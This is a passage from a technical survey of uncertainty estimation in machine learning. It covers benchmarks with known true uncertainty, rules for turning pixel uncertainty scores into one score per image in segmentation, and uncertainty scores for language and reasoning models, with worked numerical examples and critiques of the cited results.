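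The same calculation shows that the benchmark's winners miss most of the increase in epistemic uncertainty from the white wines to the red. The deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was 1.49 times as high on the red wines as on the white, close to the true ratio, while VLGP's was only 1.05 times as high and SNGP-Het's was lower. Once the effect of distance was removed, however, VLGP followed the true posterior variance much better than the ensemble, with a correlation of 0.90 against 0.37, so its estimates are better for comparing one white wine with another. The main benchmark would not reveal VLGP's weakness on the red wines, because its test inputs always come from the same table as the training data.

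Separating the two estimates mattered here, because adding the aleatoric estimate to the OOD score lowered the AUROC of FSP-Laplace on all wines from 0.950 to 0.619. In the 2024 benchmark, the aleatoric estimate was usually the better of the two at detecting corrupted photographs, but the synthetic noise in the wine data is unrelated to a wine's colour.

These results come from one pair of tables and a small matched sample, so the correlations could be quite different under another kind of shift.

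### Retraining on new datasets

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman also used invented data in *Position*, but they retrained the models instead of computing a posterior. Their main example is a curve with one input x between 0 and 1:

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise variance}=x^4$$

The curve oscillates quickly and has almost no noise on the left, and it is smooth and noisy on the right. A good method should report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

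Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new training sets from this formula and trained ten networks on each, with different random starting weights. The 200 predictions at an input vary because of both the starting weights and the training set. Suppose two networks trained on one dataset predict 1 and 3, and two trained on another predict 5 and 7. The variance within each dataset is 1, and the variance between the datasets' averages, 2 and 6, is 4, so the total variance is 5. A deep ensemble trained on the first dataset alone would capture only the variance of 1 due to the starting weights.

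The deep ensemble showed this underestimate in the experiments, and the paper reports that all the methods tested systematically underestimated epistemic uncertainty. Estimates were still too low when ensemble members trained on resampled versions of one dataset, because resampling cannot add inputs that the dataset lacks. The researchers repeated the comparison on a large real table by splitting it into 100 separate training sets and training five networks on each.

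Neither source of variance includes bias, which is the error that all the networks share. On the left of the curve, the networks smoothed over the oscillations, and most of them made the same mistake. Their disagreement was low, and they explained the leftover errors as noise. In expectation, a network that learns a mean and a variance arrives at a noise estimate of

$$\text{estimated noise}=\text{true noise}+(\text{error of the mean})^2$$

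At x = 0.2, the true noise variance is 0.0016. If the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the estimated noise variance is 0.2516, more than 150 times the true value. With 500 training points instead of 50, the epistemic estimates fell even where the predictions were still wrong.

This agrees with Wizgall and colleagues' finding that estimates follow the spread and miss the gap, although the two studies define the truth differently. Retraining averages over datasets that someone might have collected. If the actual training set has no points in one region, that average understates the uncertainty a model trained on it should have there. A posterior is based on the dataset actually collected, but computing it requires a known prior.

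Jiménez and colleagues advise users in high-stakes settings to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately on held-out data. This rule of thumb is sensible but not guaranteed to hold. They observed that some Bayesian methods gave higher estimates when data were scarce, because the models had failed to learn the function.

### The term that a model cannot compute

The decomposition by Alamri and colleagues shows where the missing bias would belong. Ordinary risk draws labels from the true distribution and grades the model's prediction. Subjective risk does the reverse: it draws labels from the model's predicted distribution and grades the true probabilities against them. It becomes large when a model gives substantial probability to outcomes that almost never happen. For the log loss and an ensemble,

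$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \text{CE}(p_m,p^*)}_{\text{subjective risk}}=\underbrace{\text{KL}(\bar p\parallel p^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The last two terms are those of the entropy decomposition, so the usual total uncertainty is the subjective risk without its bias term. On input B from the earlier ensemble example, both members predict (0.6, 0.4) and the truth is (0.1, 0.9), which gives 1.424 = 0.751 + 0 + 0.673. The bias term, 0.751, is more than half of the subjective risk.

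Under the squared loss, the bias is the squared difference between the ensemble's average prediction and the truth. This is the ensemble's regret, which epistemic estimates tracked less well than any other target in the semi-synthetic benchmark.

Alamri and colleagues also argue that whether disagreement among ensemble members counts as epistemic depends on what one deploys. If a company plans to use one member, the disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model it will get. If it uses the average of all members, the average is a single prediction, and the disagreement becomes part of its entropy. The total on input A is 0.693 nats in both cases, but there is a reason to count 0.368 of it as epistemic only when the company uses one member. The argument clarifies the terms but doesn't provide a way to test a method, because computing the bias requires the true distribution.

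### How far the results carry over

The semi-synthetic benchmark is the most direct check of epistemic estimates so far, but it requires artificial targets. Real relationships between a wine's chemistry and its quality may not resemble any of the three priors. Agreement across the priors makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one of them, but two of the three mostly produce fairly smooth functions. The random networks had to be small because exact sampling takes too much computation for large ones, and larger networks might have produced rougher functions.

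The noise is also always Gaussian, which suits most of the tested methods because they assume it. The posterior calculation uses the exact noise variance, but the methods have to learn it from at most 4,771 training rows, which adds uncertainty that the reference posterior does not include. The rank correlation also does not measure the size of the estimates, which matters to a user deciding whether a prediction is safe enough to use.

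The biggest limitation is that the experiments cover only regression. Wizgall and colleagues derive the formulas for classification but leave the experiments to future work. In their regression setup the noise is additive, so the aleatoric uncertainty is the same whichever function is true. In classification, the function itself determines how ambiguous each label is, so the prior matters much more. If the prior allows only functions that assign one certain label to each image, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 everywhere and all uncertainty is epistemic, even for a blurred photograph. Anyone building such a benchmark for images would have to decide in advance how ambiguous images can be, and that choice would partly determine the true values used to score the methods.

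## Image segmentation: combining pixel scores into one score per image

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour in a scan or the road in a street scene. Each pixel also gets an uncertainty score, so a 3D crop with 64 voxels (3D pixels) on each side has 262,144 scores. But a hospital refers whole scans to a radiologist, so the scores must be combined into one per scan. This spatial aggregation comes after an aggregator has combined the ensemble members' predictions at each pixel, and it adds its own biases.

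### The usual rules

The simplest rule takes the mean (or the sum) of all pixel scores. The patch rule slides a small window over the image and keeps the highest window average. The threshold rule averages only the scores above a fixed value. The table shows the results of all three rules on four invented images of 8 × 8 pixels, where pixels not mentioned score 0. In the first three images, the network recognizes the object and its uncertainty is limited to the object's edges. In the fourth, it barely recognizes the object.

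| Object | Pixel scores | Mean | Highest 2 × 2 patch | Mean above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 square | 0.5 on 20 edge pixels | 0.156 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 square | 0.5 on 12 edge pixels | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 × 8 strip | 0.5 on 16 edge pixels | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 × 2 square | 0.9 on all 4 pixels | 0.056 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The mean is highest for the large, clear square and lowest for the object that the network barely recognizes, which the other two rules rank first. The mean is also a third higher for the strip than for the 4 × 4 square, although both cover 16 pixels, because the strip has a longer border.

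*ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth et al., 2024) found the same bias on lung nodules, where the summed uncertainty rose with the size of the predicted nodule. Dividing the sum by that size removed the correlation in the paper's data. This can overcorrect, because an object's border grows more slowly than its area. On the grid, dividing by size gives 0.28 for the 6 × 6 square and 0.38 for the equally clear 4 × 4 square.

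Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better than Average* that the alternatives have flaws too. The threshold rule's score can fall when uncertainty rises. If two pixels have scores of 0.9 and 0.65 and the threshold is 0.7, the result is 0.9. Raising both scores by 0.1 brings the second pixel over the threshold, and the result drops to 0.875. A related rule averages the most uncertain pixels, taking a fixed share of the image, so its score depends on the amount of empty background. For the 2 × 2 square, the top eighth of the pixels averages 0.45, but cropping away half of the image, all of it background, doubles this to 0.9.

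A different approach compares whole predicted masks. The Dice score measures the overlap of two masks A and B, from 0 for none to 1 for identical masks:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

An ensemble of five networks gives five masks, which form ten pairs. The average Dice score over the pairs is a confidence score, so a low average means high uncertainty. If two members agree on the 6 × 6 square except that one leaves out a column, their Dice score is 0.91. The same one-column difference on the 2 × 2 square gives 0.67. Pairwise Dice therefore reacts more strongly to small objects, which is the opposite of the mean's bias.

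### ValUES: varying one part at a time

Kahl and colleagues split an uncertainty method into four parts: the network architecture, the prediction model, the uncertainty measure at each pixel and the aggregation rule. Papers often change one part but give the competing methods a crude version of another, such as simply averaging the pixel scores, so readers cannot tell which part caused an improvement. Their framework, ValUES, keeps the architecture fixed for each dataset and varies the other three parts.

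The five prediction models are a single network, dropout, an ensemble of five networks, test-time augmentation and a stochastic segmentation network. Test-time augmentation runs flipped and noisy copies of an image through one network. A stochastic segmentation network is trained to produce several plausible masks for the same image. The main uncertainty measures are the three terms of the entropy decomposition.

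Kahl and colleagues generated 3D images of spheres so that they could control both kinds of uncertainty. They introduced aleatoric uncertainty by blurring the edges and simulating three raters who drew outlines of different sizes. To introduce epistemic uncertainty, they tested the networks on cubes and on spheres with new shades or positions.

They also used two real sources. The first was a set of 901 lung nodules from CT scans, each outlined by four raters. In one test, the researchers trained the networks on solid or partly solid nodules and then applied them to non-solid ones. In the other, they trained the networks on benign nodules and applied them to malignant ones. The second source was street scenes, with training images from a video game and unfamiliar images from real cities. For these scenes, the researchers created ambiguity themselves by switching the labels of five classes,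 such as "road", with a probability of one third.

An aleatoric measure should match the raters' disagreement pixel by pixel and should not detect the shift to unfamiliar images, while an epistemic measure should do the reverse. The table shows the ensemble's results with the patch rule. The first two columns of numbers are correlations with disagreement on familiar images, and the last two are AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar ones.

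| Dataset | Disagreement, aleatoric | Disagreement, epistemic | Shift, aleatoric | Shift, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated spheres | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Nodules, non-solid | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Nodules, malignant | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street scenes | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

Kahl and colleagues conclude that separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty works on simulated data but does not necessarily work on real data. On the simulated spheres, separation helped only when blur made some images ambiguous. The AUROCs in the table come from a test with blurred spheres among the familiar images. When neither the training nor the test images were blurred, the aleatoric measure detected the shift about as well as the epistemic one (0.94 against 0.95).

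On the nodules, both measures matched the raters' disagreement to a similar degree. The raters mostly disagreed about where a nodule ends, and both measures tend to be high there. The street scenes show a clear separation, but their ambiguity was artificial. Only the nodules have natural ambiguity, and the non-solid test was small, with 20 non-solid and 42 other nodules, so an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.08.

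The result for malignant nodules also depends on the aggregation rule. With the threshold rule instead of the patch rule, the AUROC was 0.53 for the aleatoric measure and 0.75 for the epistemic one, which makes separating the two types of uncertainty seem useful. However, the patch rule gave better detection with either measure.

The stochastic network was much better at finding the switched labels in the street scenes. Its aleatoric measure had a correlation of 0.70 with them because it marked whole ambiguous areas, while the other models mainly marked borders. But on the nodules, its epistemic measure matched the raters slightly better than its aleatoric measure did.

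ValUES also addresses a dispute about test-time augmentation, which two widely cited papers had presented as a way to capture aleatoric uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues argue that a network learns in training to make the same prediction for an image and its flipped copy, so if the predictions differ, the image is probably unlike the training data. In their tests, disagreement between the copies behaved much like disagreement within an ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the street scenes.

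### How much the rule matters

ValUES tests the methods on five tasks: OOD detection, active learning, failure detection, calibration and ambiguity modelling. Ambiguity modelling compares the predictions with the raters' different outlines. Failure detection is selective prediction with one minus the Dice score as the risk.

Epistemic measures did best at OOD detection, aleatoric ones at ambiguity modelling and total uncertainty at calibration, as expected from theory. Epistemic measures did best at failure detection on the nodules, but aleatoric ones did best on the street scenes. Ensembles were the most reliable prediction model overall, and test-time augmentation was often a substitute that needed less compute. In active learning, the methods barely beat random selection on the malignant nodules and the street scenes.

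The aggregation rule could matter more than any of these choices. When the ensemble's total uncertainty was used to detect real photographs among the street scenes, the same networks and pixel scores gave an AUROC of 0.33 under the patch rule and 0.72 under the sum. This is probably because almost every street scene contains some very uncertain patch, whereas the change from game to photograph affects the whole image.

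No aggregation rule was best in every case. In active learning, for example, the patch rule did better on the nodules, while the sum did better on the street scenes. Kahl and colleagues recommend comparing several rules on one's own data. The comparison needs examples of the cases that the score should detect, but no retraining.

### Failure detection in medical scans

*Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes, 2020) compared three aggregation methods on brain tumours, and more sophisticated methods detected failures better. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to five collections of 3D scans and a simplified set of 2D brain images. Most test sets included a realistic change from the training data, such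 as scans from other hospitals or scanner makers. The kidney scans had no such change but contained enough difficult cases to test failure detection.

The metric is the area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better), again with one minus the Dice score as the risk. The pixel scores are entropies of the predicted probabilities. The table gives averages over five training runs on the 3D scans.

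| Method | Brain | Covid | Heart | Kidney | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, mean | 0.201 | 0.365 | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.273 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.166 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble, mean without borders | 0.136 | 0.303 | 0.125 | 0.137 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble, patch | 0.140 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Ensemble, trained rule | 0.115 | 0.254 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.365 |
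| Ensemble, quality regression | 0.110 | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.302 |
| Dropout, pairwise Dice | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.128 | 0.089 | 0.248 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 0.105 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.230 |

The trained rule is a random forest that predicts the Dice score from five simple features, such as the size of the predicted object and the average confidence inside it. Quality regression uses a second network to predict the Dice score from the image and the mask.

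Ensembles with pairwise Dice had the lowest risk on all six datasets, although the differences on the prostate scans were too small to matter. On the other four 3D datasets, replacing the mean with pairwise Dice lowered the risk more than replacing a single network with an ensemble. On the Covid scans, for example, the ensemble lowered the risk by 0.034 and pairwise Dice by a further 0.091.

This gain may not come only from better spatial aggregation. The mean averages total uncertainty across pixels, whereas pairwise Dice measures only disagreement between members. Zenk and colleagues did not apply the mean or patch rule to mutual information, so their comparison changes both the uncertainty measure and the aggregation rule.

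Pairwise Dice also resembles the metric used to evaluate it. It treats one member's mask as the truth and scores another member's mask against it, much as the loss-based formulas do for classification. To check whether this resemblance determined the result, Zenk and colleagues evaluated the methods again using the distance between the predicted and true surfaces, and the ranking stayed very similar.

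The trained rule beat the mean on every dataset except the prostate scans, where it did much worse, possibly because there were only 26 training scans. Quality regression also did poorly there. *Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation under Domain Shift with Heteroscedastic Regression* proposes a version of quality regression that also predicts the uncertainty of its quality estimate.

Zenk and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis detector. On most datasets it was the best method for telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but it was not among the best at finding failures. On the Covid scans its risk was 0.285, compared with 0.240 for the ensemble with pairwise Dice.

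Like mutual information, pairwise Dice misses failures that all members share. In one kidney scan, the members all wrongly marked the same region outside the kidneys. Even so, *Liver cancer segmentator*, a tool for outlining liver metastases, starts from the average pairwise Dice of five models and adjusts it for domain-specific factors.

### Using the object and the pattern

Guarino and colleagues compared a wider range of rules, mainly on dropout networks, in ten test scenarios from six image collections. Several of the rules use the predicted mask. The class rules average the uncertainty within each predicted class except the background, then average over the classes. The foreground rule averages the uncertainty of the n most uncertain pixels in the whole image, where n is the number of pixels in the predicted object. These rules adapt to the object's size, but they have no pixels to average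 if the network misses the only object in an image.

Other rules describe where the uncertainty lies. Each pixel i with uncertainty u_i gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which is high if, for example, the pixel lies on a sharp edge in the uncertainty map. The spatial mass ratio is the share of uncertainty in such places:

$$\text{SMR}=\frac{\sum_i u_i w_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

*Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a similar measure for object borders. It divides the mean uncertainty near the border by the sum of that mean and the mean away from the border. If the mean is 0.4 near the border and 0.1 away from it, the result is 0.8, and doubling every score doesn't change it.

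Such ratios describe the pattern of uncertainty rather than its amount, so a high value does not by itself mean that an image is risky. In the street scenes, the real photographs had blurrier uncertainty maps than the familiar game images, and therefore a lower edge ratio. To handle this, Guarino and colleagues compute several scores for each image in a familiar set and fit a probability distribution to those scores. The combined score is high when a new image's scores are improbable under that distribution. The method needs no unfamiliar examples, and it can also flag an image on which the network is unusually confident.

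For OOD detection, the class rules and the combined score did best. The mean was close to chance in six of the ten scenarios, but did very well on the malignant nodules, which tend to be larger. For failure detection, the foreground rule ranked first and the mean last. The class rule that weights classes by their size did poorly there because many errors occurred in small objects.

The paper's results support using the predicted mask more than they support its conclusion that rules with explicit spatial features consistently do better. The foreground and class rules, which ignore the pattern of uncertainty, matched or beat the combined score.

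The reported p-values are also too small. Some are close to zero at machine precision, although the test cannot produce a p-value below 1/1,024 with ten scenarios. The analysis apparently treated the 500 random resamples of each test set as independent observations. Four scenarios had only 25 familiar test images. The mean's poor OOD results also depended partly on the uncertainty method, since the mean ranked seventh instead of twelfth when the pixel scores came from plain softmax probabilities.

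The study still adds to the evidence against using the mean by default, and its alternatives need only one set of pixel scores. Guarino and colleagues did not test pairwise Dice, so it is unclear whether the foreground rule could perform as well with less computation.

The best rule for combining pixel scores depends on whether the uncertainty is local or spread over the image, so a test set should contain both kinds. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents a synthetic driving dataset with both. It includes normal scenes, scenes with objects absent from the training data, and scenes with adverse conditions at two levels of severity. An unfamiliar object may cover so few pixels that the mean pixel score hardly changes, while adverse conditions across a whole scene should raise it.

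## Language models: combining token scores into one score per answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. As with pixels, scoring the whole output requires combining these values into one. Text is harder to score because many wordings can express the same answer. A low probability may therefore only reflect a choice between phrasings, and a benchmark has to decide whether an answer is right when it doesn't match the reference answer word for word.

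### Four scores for one answer

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "The capital is Canberra". If each word is one token, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.252. Its negative logarithm is a sum over the L tokens:

$$-\ln P(y\mid x)=-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)$$

Here x is the question, y_l is token l, and y_{<l} stands for the tokens before it.

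Suppose that ten sampled answers to the same question include "Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra" twice, "Sydney" twice and "The capital is Sydney" once. Asked how sure it is, the model writes "90%". This gives four uncertainty scores:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.693 + 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.357 | 1.378 |
| Length-normalized version | 1.378 / 4 | 0.345 |
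| Semantic entropy | Entropy of (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 |
| Stated confidence | 1 − 0.9 | 0.1 |

Half of the sum comes from the word "The", which has nothing to do with the choice of city. Dividing the sum by the answer's length can make a longer answer look more certain, even when the model is just as unsure of the city. If the model had written "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and given each of the two extra words a probability of 0.99, the sum would rise slightly to 1.398, but the average would fall to 0.233.

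Semantic entropy avoids both problems by grouping answers with the same meaning. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is 1.557 over the five wordings but 0.611 over the two cities. The drawback is the extra computation needed to generate and compare several answers. Stated confidence takes little computation and doesn't require access to the probabilities, but it may not agree with them.

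### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared about thirty such methods. They used four question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA (general knowledge), MMLU (multiple choice) and GSM8k (school mathematics), and three others that require translation or summarization. The main experiments used two open models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B.

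The metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It takes the area under the selective-prediction curve, with output quality in place of accuracy, and compares it with the areas for a random ordering and for the best possible one:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{best}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

If quality means accuracy, the PRR is one minus the rescaled area of Paplhám and colleagues, so a perfect score gets 1 and a random one gets 0. The earlier example with four predictions has a PRR of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. Unlike the AUROC, the PRR also works with graded quality, without a threshold above which a translation counts as correct. For most tasks, Vashurin and colleagues measured quality with AlignScore, a model that checks whether two texts are factually consistent.

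| Method | Source of the score | Questions, Stable LM | Questions, Mistral | Generation, Stable LM | Generation, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Product of token probabilities | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity | Length-normalized log-probability | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| CCP | Token alternatives that change the meaning | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups of sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
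| SAR | Probabilities weighted by relevance to the meaning | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Degree matrix | Average dissimilarity of sampled answers | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| P(True) | The model's check of its own answer | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the training texts | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

"Generation" means translation and summarization. The degree-matrix score is simple to compute. In the Canberra example, the score is 1 − (7² + 3²)/10² = 0.42 if two answers have a similarity of 1 when they name the same city and 0 when they don't.

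Sequence probability was among the best methods for question answering, although it needs only one answer. Methods that compare several samples did better at generation. Vashurin and colleagues recommend these methods for longer outputs in general, partly because of an analysis that groups outputs by length. In that analysis, the degree matrix had a PRR of up to 0.78 on long outputs. Its PRR on individual tasks with long outputs was only 0.21 to 0.34. The analysis apparently pools all tasks, and average quality, measured by AlignScore, was at most 0.07 for summaries but more than 0.8 for translations. An uncertainty score can therefore get a high PRR just by being higher on summaries than on translations. On GSM8k, which also has long answers, sequence probability beat the degree matrix with both models.

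How well stated confidence worked depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the best version of stated confidence had a PRR of 0.44 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.32 for the best sampling method. On TriviaQA, sampling did better, with 0.60 compared with 0.55. With the chat version of Stable LM, stated confidence averaged at most 0.25 over three question datasets, while the best sampling method averaged 0.38.

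A user may also want to know which statement in a long text is wrong. Vashurin and colleagues had models write biographies in four languages and used GPT-4 to label each claim as supported or not. GPT-4's labels matched human labels on 98% of the English claims checked and 89% of those in the other languages. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) was the best method or tied for best in every language. On Mistral's English claims, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability.

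CCP ignores alternatives that change what the sentence is about. Suppose a model writes "born in York", with a probability of 0.5 for "York", 0.2 for "Leeds" and 0.3 for "a", as in "a small town". Only "Leeds" contradicts the claim, so CCP excludes "a" and uses 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71 instead of 0.5.

### When the correctness measure depends on length

Many benchmarks grade an answer by its overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, for example, is based on the longest sequence of words they share. Its usual version, F1, combines the fraction of the answer's words that match with the fraction of the reference's words that do. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has fractions of 1/6 and 1, which give an F1 of 0.29. This is below the common threshold of 0.5, so the correct answer counts as wrong.

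Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that errors in marking answers right or wrong can distort a ranking of uncertainty scores. If the errors are unrelated to the scores, they add noise and at worst pull every AUROC towards 0.5. But the summed log-probability tends to make long answers look uncertain, so its AUROC rises when answers are marked wrong only for being long.

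Suppose a test contains two correct answers, one short and one long, and two wrong answers, also one short and one long. If the uncertainty score is the answer's length, its true AUROC is 0.5. If the correctness measure mistakenly marks the long correct answer as wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness measures, on four question datasets and four models. The ranking of methods changed with the correctness measure. Answer length, used alone as an uncertainty score, was competitive under measures based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The researchers also had people rate 450 answers, and the language-model judges, including AlignScore, agreed best with those ratings.

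They therefore recommend using a language model as the judge, after checking it against human ratings on the task at hand. However, a judge and an uncertainty method that rely on the same model may make the same errors.

The translation results in the LM-Polygraph benchmark may show a related problem. With Stable LM on French–English translation, the degree matrix scored 0.21 to SAR's 0.09 under AlignScore, but 0.29 to SAR's 0.44 under COMET, a metric made for translation. The degree matrix uses a model that checks whether one text implies another, which is close to what AlignScore does. Its lead under AlignScore may therefore come partly from errors the two share.

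### Questions with several right answers

Most question datasets have one right answer per question, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0. A score for total uncertainty then also works as an epistemic score, so testing on these datasets cannot show whether a method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built a test with known ambiguity from two datasets of questions that have several valid answers, MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions). They estimated the true distribution over each question's answers from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key terms. For the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts for heat, fuel and oxygen were 31, 32 and 25, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

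As in the regret task for images, the true epistemic uncertainty is the log-loss regret KL(p* ∥ p), where p* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's. The metric is the probability that an uncertainty score puts two questions in the same order as the true value, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over six language models, with TriviaQA as the dataset without ambiguity:

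| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network on internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random. This is accurate for mutual information on MAQA*, but some scores did slightly better than random on AmbigQA*.

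When a question has one right answer, the epistemic uncertainty is −ln p(right answer). If a model spreads its probability evenly over three answers, the right one gets 1/3 and the epistemic uncertainty is 1.10 nats, so high entropy always means high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty, because a good model rarely gives a wrong answer high probability.

Neither rule holds when a question has several right answers. A model that predicts the true distribution for the fire triangle question, (0.35, 0.36, 0.29), has an entropy of 1.09 and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of only 0.11 but an epistemic uncertainty of 1.91, so entropy ranks the two predictions in the wrong order. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula applied to a single predicted distribution can solve this problem, because any prediction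 exactly matches one possible true distribution and is far from another.

An ensemble provides more information, but the proof covers mutual information too. For example, mutual information is at its maximum when three members are each certain of a different answer. If the true distribution is uniform over those three answers, the average prediction is exactly right and the regret is 0. As with the lucky guess in the semi-synthetic benchmark, a regret of 0 doesn't show that the ensemble had learned the true distribution. The proof therefore rules out mutual information as a reliable measure of regret, but not as a measure of what the members have failed to learn.

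The choice of true distribution is also debatable. A model that always answers "heat" is right every time, but this test penalizes it for not matching how often Wikipedia mentions fuel and oxygen. Counts from another large text collection gave similar distributions, which supports the counting method but doesn't resolve this objection. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

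*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that the uncertainty scores of correct responses rise when a question has several valid answers, but that scores can be too low when the question is underspecified. If a question about "the president" doesn't name a country, a model may assume the same country every time, so its samples agree. For some models, stated confidence was better at detecting underspecified questions.

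Samples can also agree on a plainly wrong answer, just as ensemble members can. A third paper titled *Position* argues that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, which increases the compute needed for sampling and makes token probabilities harder to interpret. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning makes token probabilities less reliable as uncertainty scores in models that handle images and text, probably because the steps often already contain the answer. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 without reasoning but 0.99 after writing "so it must be Canberra", even if that conclusion was a guess.

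Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, therefore used only the text output. They tested three open models on 17 tasks and compared stated confidence, agreement between samples, and the average of the two. The table gives AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related | Humanities and other |
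|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples beat either score alone over eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so many answers tie, and stated confidence breaks the ties.

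The unusually large gain in mathematics depends on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems that counts for a third of the average. Replacing one stated confidence with the two-sample combination raised the AUROC by 0.231 on AIME but by 0.068 and 0.090 on the two larger mathematics sets, much closer to the gain of 0.064 in the other subjects. The paper's statement that agreement never overtook stated confidence is true of the averages but not of every task. On law questions with eight samples, agreement scored 0.668 and stated confidence 0.594.

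In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) left out sampling because of the computation it requires. They collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models and trained separate networks to predict from a trace whether its answer was right. The test questions came from different datasets than the training questions and covered medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general knowledge.

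The best AUROC was 0.672, from a network that read the trace as text. A version of this network that also used the division of the trace into steps had the best ECE, 0.148, and an AUROC of 0.670. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' table therefore shows almost no trade-off between ranking and calibration among the best methods, although they conclude that the trade-off is persistent. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.603 and the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.279. More importantly, even the best methods ranked answers only moderately well. The six models have between 4 and 33 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

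*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score to grade the stated confidence of 15 frontier models, though on only 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, but several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating suitably low confidence.

Even a fairly accurate model can have a larger average squared error than random guessing. With four options, guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives an average squared error of 0.19. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% confidence has an error of 0.27.

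### Agents

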